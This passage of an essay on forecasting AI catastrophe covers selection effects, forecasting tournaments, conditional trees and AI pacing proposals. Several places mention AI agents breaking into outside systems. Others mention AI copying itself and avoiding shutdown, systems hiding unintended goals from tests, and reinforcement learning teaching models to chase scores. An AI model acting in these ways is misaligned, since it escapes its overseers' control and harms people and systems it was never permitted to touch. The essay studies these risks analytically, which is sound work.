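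However, the plans are to build the capability, not to cause the disaster. Recht writes that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets, but he offers little evidence for this. In "AI 2027", the fictional company loses control of its AI unintentionally.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also thinks the industry has shaped the debate. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger recently put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Ball complains that journalists hardly question where such claims come from, and thinks the real answer to them should address their framing rather than their probabilities. If someone benefits from a warning, that is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether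 the warning is true.

### Why nobody can find a past extinction

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone looking back at past forecasts of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, however great the danger was. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence people can find depends on their being alive to find it.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let P be the probability of an enormous catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, and let Q be the probability that humans survive it. Among people who exist afterwards, the probability that their past contains such a catastrophe is

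PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If 100 planets like Earth each faced a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that people had a 20 percent chance of surviving, we would expect it to strike ten planets and people to survive on two of them. That would leave 92 planets with people, and only two of those, or about 2 percent, would have traces of a catastrophe. People who judged the risk from their own planet's history would therefore greatly underestimate it.

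*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a way to estimate how often disasters destroy whole planets, even though observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, because later ones would seldom last long enough for intelligent life to evolve. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters are rare. But the method covers only disasters not caused by humans, so it can't be used for AI.

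Philosophers disagree about how much the effect matters. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record. One reason to doubt the simple model is that it treats P as known. If P were 0.9 instead of 0.1, only 28 of the 100 planets would still have people, instead of 92. If people may count their own existence as evidence, being alive therefore gives them some reason to think that P is low.

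Whoever is right, the effect is no reason to discount most failed alarms, because hundreds of millions of famine deaths or a worldwide failure of computers would have left plenty of witnesses. The record of smaller catastrophes is also evidence about the risk of extinction. If new technology often came close to wiping people out, there should have been disasters that killed a tenth or a third of humanity, but even the Second World War killed only about 3 percent. That record is reassuring about dangers that come in many sizes, but much less so about one that would arrive all at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligence.

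### Two readers with the same evidence

Suppose two readers, Ruth and Omar, agree on nearly everything. They think that if AI is like the failed alarms, the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, and that if it is like a more capable rival, the risk is 30 percent. They disagree only about which class fits. Ruth gives the rival class a 5 percent chance of being the right one, and Omar gives it 60 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

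Ruth's overall risk estimate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 percent, and Omar's is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 30 = 18.4 percent.

Then both read about the agents that broke into outside systems. They agree that such incidents are twice as likely if AI is like a rival, so each doubles the odds on that class. Ruth's odds go from 5:95 to 10:95, and Omar's from 60:40 to 120:40.

| | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
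| Chance that the rival class fits, before | 5% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe, before | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Chance that the rival class fits, after | 9.5% | 75% |
| Risk of catastrophe, after | 3.8% | 22.8% |

Both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 16 percentage points to 19. The whole gap comes from their initial judgements about which class fits, since they use the same numbers for everything else. Ruth would need about five independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one to reach the 60 percent where Omar started.

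The same numbers roughly show how much failed alarms should lower an estimate. Someone certain that AI belongs to the rival class would put the risk at 30 percent. If they came to think there was an even chance that AI belongs with the failed alarms, their estimate would fall to 15.5 percent. It would fall to 3.9 percent if they were 90 percent sure, and to 1.3 percent if they were 99 percent sure. Past failures can therefore lower an estimate a great deal, but only someone almost certain that AI belongs with the failed alarms can get close to 1 percent.

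### What happened when forecasters argued about it

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether such disagreements shrink when people discuss them. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade each other.

The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the figures for extinction from any cause were 6 percent for experts on the various dangers and 1 percent for superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments.

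These estimates may be less reliable than they look, because they can depend on who is asked and how. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, the public's estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Such changes probably affect practised forecasters less, but nobody has shown how much less.

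Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that could be checked by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. But both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and overall they were about equally accurate.

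Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Most of the questions concerned measurable trends over two or three years, so this is what one would expect if forecasting a trend and judging its consequences are different skills.

The superforecasters' larger error about AI progress should raise their risk estimates somewhat, but perhaps not by much. When the institute asked them to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the extinction risk rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent. Most of them doubted both that AI would advance quickly and that such advances would lead to extinction.

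### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagree

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

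The sceptics and the worried group hardly disagreed about the trend. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

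Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The worried group thought that many things would have to go right for people to survive. One sceptic cited Y2K as an example of theories that turned out to have little to do with reality.

The researchers looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the sides closer together. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even this would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair. A yes would move the sceptic in that pair from 0.20 to 0.22 percent and the worried expert from 22.9 to 30.5 percent, multiplying the sceptic's odds by about 1.1 and the expert's by about 1.5. If the sceptic had reacted as strongly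 as the expert, the sceptic's new estimate would still have been only 0.3 percent. As with Ruth and Omar, their starting points explain nearly all of the difference between their estimates.

Participants disagreed about whether a clear sign of powerful AI would be good or bad news. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, ten participants would raise their risk estimates and eight would lower them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

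The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. The two groups agreed more about a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Several sceptics also said that even their own low figures were high enough to worry them.

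### What newer forecasts show

Newer surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute found much less disagreement between experts and superforecasters about how important AI will be. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations in nine months, superforecasters by more. Experts give a 35 percent chance, and superforecasters 34 percent, that AI's effect on society by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity. The two groups also give similar chances to even larger effects.

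For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters directly about harm, in May and June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 a single event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

They also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of such a catastrophe from AI:

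| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepted the figures for 2100 and thought each case equally likely would put the risk at 6 percent. If they then learned that progress was rapid, they would raise it to 10 percent. These experts therefore think that the trend matters a good deal, but that even very capable AI would probably not cause a catastrophe this century. In their comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one.

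Nobody can check the last column yet, and agreement among experts is weak evidence about an event that has never happened. But these experts estimated the link between the trend and its consequences, and the old alarms mostly lacked such estimates.

### What failed alarms give people reason to ask

Past failed alarms justify asking for evidence of every step between a capability and a disaster. Someone who predicts an AI takeover should be able to show that systems acquire goals nobody intended, keep those goals when people try to remove them, hide them from tests, and could hold power against organised resistance. Even alarming evidence for the first step doesn't establish the last.

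Sceptics also need evidence about who would stop a harmful AI system, how those people would notice the problem, and whether they would have enough time. "People have always adapted" is a good summary of what happened with food and copper, but it doesn't answer these questions. A sceptic who can answer them has a much stronger case than one who can only list Ehrlich's mistakes.

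## How should people forecast consequences and act on them?

Most of the old warnings were too vague about the step from trend to harm for anyone to score it. A forecaster can avoid this by writing the linking assumption as a question with a condition, an outcome, a threshold and a date. Paul Ehrlich could have asked, "If world population passes 4.3 billion by 1980, will famines have killed more than 100 million people since 1970?" Population passed that level, and the answer was no. Under the squared penalty from the flu example, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score, a forecast of 90 percent would have scored 0.81 and a forecast of 10 percent would have scored 0.01.

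A *conditional forecast* estimates the probability of an impact if a trend occurs, or P(impact | trend). It is best to also ask for the probability of the same impact if the trend does not occur. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of mass unemployment whether or not AI improves isn't claiming that better AI would make mass unemployment more likely.

But "given" doesn't mean "because of". In the snow example, the bus is more likely to be missing on mornings when the council sends out its salt lorries, because the council sends them when it snows. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies, since officials who know only that an event has a 20 percent chance can't tell whether they can do anything about it. This is good advice as long as the question compares policies in otherwise identical circumstances.

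### A tree for one misuse claim

A *conditional tree* joins several conditional forecasts into a diagram that branches at each uncertain event. Forecasters could draw one for the claim that AI will let amateurs cause epidemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

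The median expert put this risk at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

To turn these figures into a tree, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI gives novices this ability, and an even chance that the safeguards are in place if it does. (Both numbers are invented.)

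| Can half of novices make the virus with AI? | Are the safeguards in place? | Chance of this branch | Risk of an epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 10% | 1.25% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 0.4% |
| No | Either | 80% | 0.3% |

The overall risk is

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.405 percent

The experts gave the 0.3 percent figure for all cases together, so it is slightly too high for the last row. If safeguards were certain, the total would fall to 0.32 percent, and if there were none, it would rise to 0.49 percent.

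Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030 on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that this ability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 percent.

But an AI that passes a test about laboratory work may not help a beginner do that work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of those with AI completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent with only the internet. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 40 and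 30 percent.

The trend arrived years early, but the expected effect didn't appear. The trial can't rule out modest help from AI, because only a handful of people in each group finished. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now far out of date. The forecasters reacted sensibly, lowering their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also said their median estimate would be 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without.

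### Which questions are worth asking?

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change someone's mind about what matters in the end. *Value of information* measures this as the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is. If *p* is the probability of the final outcome before the answer and *q* is the probability after it, the size of the change is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

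The share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove is the average divided by the most that any answer could provide, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). In the tree, learning whether novices can make the virus would move the risk from 0.405 percent to either 0.825 or 0.3 percent, so that question is expected to remove about 1.7 percent of the uncertainty.

Most of the questions researchers have compared for AI risk would remove even less than this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about events that might come before human extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of them alongside popular questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

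The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, would remove 6.3 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. Superforecasters expected to learn most from questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about whether anyone had made advanced AI safe. These results are tentative because only eight people rated the questions. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened some of the questions to the public, which should help.

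Even a well-worded conditional question can't be scored if its condition never happens. If forecasters make a pair of forecasts, one assuming the condition happens and one assuming it doesn't, only one of them can be scored. A tree with three yes-or-no conditions has eight paths, only one of which will occur. Forecasters can therefore say almost anything about what would follow an unlikely condition, with little risk of being proved wrong.

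Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Even if the condition is met, a year without an epidemic fits a forecast of 0.4 percent almost as well as one of 1.25 percent. The best remedy is probably to split the link into steps that people can test within months, as the laboratory trial did, and to score forecasters on many such steps.

### When is it better to prevent than to repair?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast doesn't settle what to do. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Value of Imperfect Information*, uses the example of an umbrella that costs $5 to bring, when getting wet costs $50. It is worth bringing if the chance of rain is above 5/50, or 10 percent. More generally, prevention pays when

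C < p × H

where C is the cost of prevention, *p* is the chance of the harm if nobody acts, and H is the cost of the harm, including repairs and whatever nobody can repair. (If prevention works only some of the time, *p* should be the amount by which it lowers the chance.) The figures below are invented, but the systems resemble some that the Y2K bug threatened.

| System | Cost of preventing | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
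| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic door | $300 | 10% | $200 for an ordinary lock | $20 | Fix on failure |
| Payroll program | $100,000 | 50% | $1 million in late wages and rushed repairs | $500,000 | Prevent |
| Prenatal test | $100,000 | 1% | $50 million in harm that nobody can undo | $500,000 | Prevent |

The prenatal test is 50 times less likely to fail than the payroll program, yet it justifies the same spending. A low probability alone is therefore not a reason to ignore a warning. Fixing a system only after it fails also requires somebody to notice the failure, which took months in the real case.

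This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a large enough H can justify anything. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone can invent a danger and assign it that probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument can justify almost any level of spending on precautions. They add that the downsides of precaution are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

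One safeguard is to ask how much the proposed action would lower the probability of the harm, which is often much harder to show than the danger itself. Another is to weigh the action's own possible harms by their probability in the same way, since a policy can also have a small chance of doing enormous harm, or a large chance of doing serious harm to people who had no say in it.

### Sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China

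Acting on a wrong claim about consequences did the most harm where governments tried to prevent births. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay took up population control, and officials received quotas for sterilisations. Some teachers lost pay if they didn't recruit enough people, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the next, most of them men. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

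Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, partly because of the campaign, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. Vasectomy has never recovered its popularity in India, so women have undergone nearly all the sterilisations since. The birth rate kept falling gradually without mass compulsion, and Indian women now have about two children on average.

Historians disagree about how much foreign predictions of famine were to blame. In the 1960s the United States had used food aid to press India to do more about population growth, and the World Bank and other donors supported India's programme. But India had promoted family planning since 1952, and many of its own officials feared overpopulation before Ehrlich wrote about it. The forecasts probably gave officials a justification, and the emergency gave them the power to use force.

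In China, population projections had a more direct role. Song Jian, a missile scientist, had met European researchers whose work applied control theory to population and was influenced by *The Limits to Growth*. He and his colleagues calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. The arithmetic was sound, but fertility had already fallen from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979. This decline happened during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families, which was itself often coercive.

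From 1980, the Chinese government told most couples to have only one child. It later allowed many rural families a second if the first was a girl, and it ended the policy in 2015. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Because many parents wanted a son, the policy also contributed to a severe shortage of girls. In the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, when the normal figure is about 105.

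The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that Song's projections were decisive because they made a drastic policy look like a scientific necessity. Others give them less weight because senior leaders were already calling for one child per couple in 1979, before his figures were widely known.

Researchers also disagree about what the policy achieved. The government credited it with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang replied in 2013 that most of the fall in fertility came before the policy, and that fertility also fell in countries without one. Thailand, for example, went from about 5.6 children per woman in 1970 to just over two in 1990 with a voluntary programme. Daniel Goodkind, another demographer, has defended a figure close to the government's, but as the effect of all China's birth restrictions since 1970.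 Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the restrictions prevented poverty. China's population grew by about 400 million between 1980 and 2015 while incomes rose many times over. Having fewer children to support may have helped incomes for a while, but it has also left the country ageing fast.

Both governments treated a forecast as certain and gave very little weight to the harm their own measures did. They also chose measures that would be hard to reverse if the forecast proved wrong.

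### What should trigger action on AI?

Sarma and colleagues advise that what triggers action on AI should depend on the kind of harm. Safety and security measures should respond to the trend in what AI systems have shown they can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Labour policy can respond to observed consequences such as lost jobs and lower wages.

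This fits the cost table well, because a government can compensate people who lose their jobs but can't undo an epidemic. A government that waits for job losses before acting still has to prepare, since unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build. Capability triggers also produce false alarms. The virology test would have triggered one in April 2025, although the later trial found no sign that AI helped novices in the laboratory. Partly for such reasons, Sarma and colleagues oppose automatic trip wires and prefer thresholds that prompt reassessment.

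Proposals from AI companies in late 2026 rely more on fixed rules. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes his later proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait applies when a new model advances the frontier of capabilities, whether or not anyone has seen signs of danger, so the trigger is based on a trend.

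A short wait does little harm if the danger proves imaginary, and companies can drop it later, unlike a sterilisation. But it may achieve little. Amodei had written of gaining a year or two, but Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

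Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and whether rivals would stop too, and better measurements of capability won't settle either point.

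OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different rule, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

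Perplexity also measures a trend, and it is only indirectly related to any consequence. The rule is better designed than a fixed wait in one respect, because lifting the limit requires evidence about the link between the trend and its consequences, specifically whether people can understand and monitor what the systems do. Its success depends on how strict that test of safeguards is.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to relying on perplexity. He points out that it doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which would be unfortunate if Paul Christiano is right that it teaches systems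 to chase high scores instead of doing what people want.

Some evidence supports Kaplan's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best ones did. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

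None of these company proposals uses an observed harm as its main trigger. This is reasonable for a takeover that people couldn't reverse, because a rule triggered by the harm itself would take effect too late. Smaller failures, such as agents breaking into outside systems, could serve as an additional trigger, and they are closer to the feared consequence than perplexity is. But a company that had to slow down after each reported incident would have a strong reason not to report incidents, so outside inspectors would have to count them.
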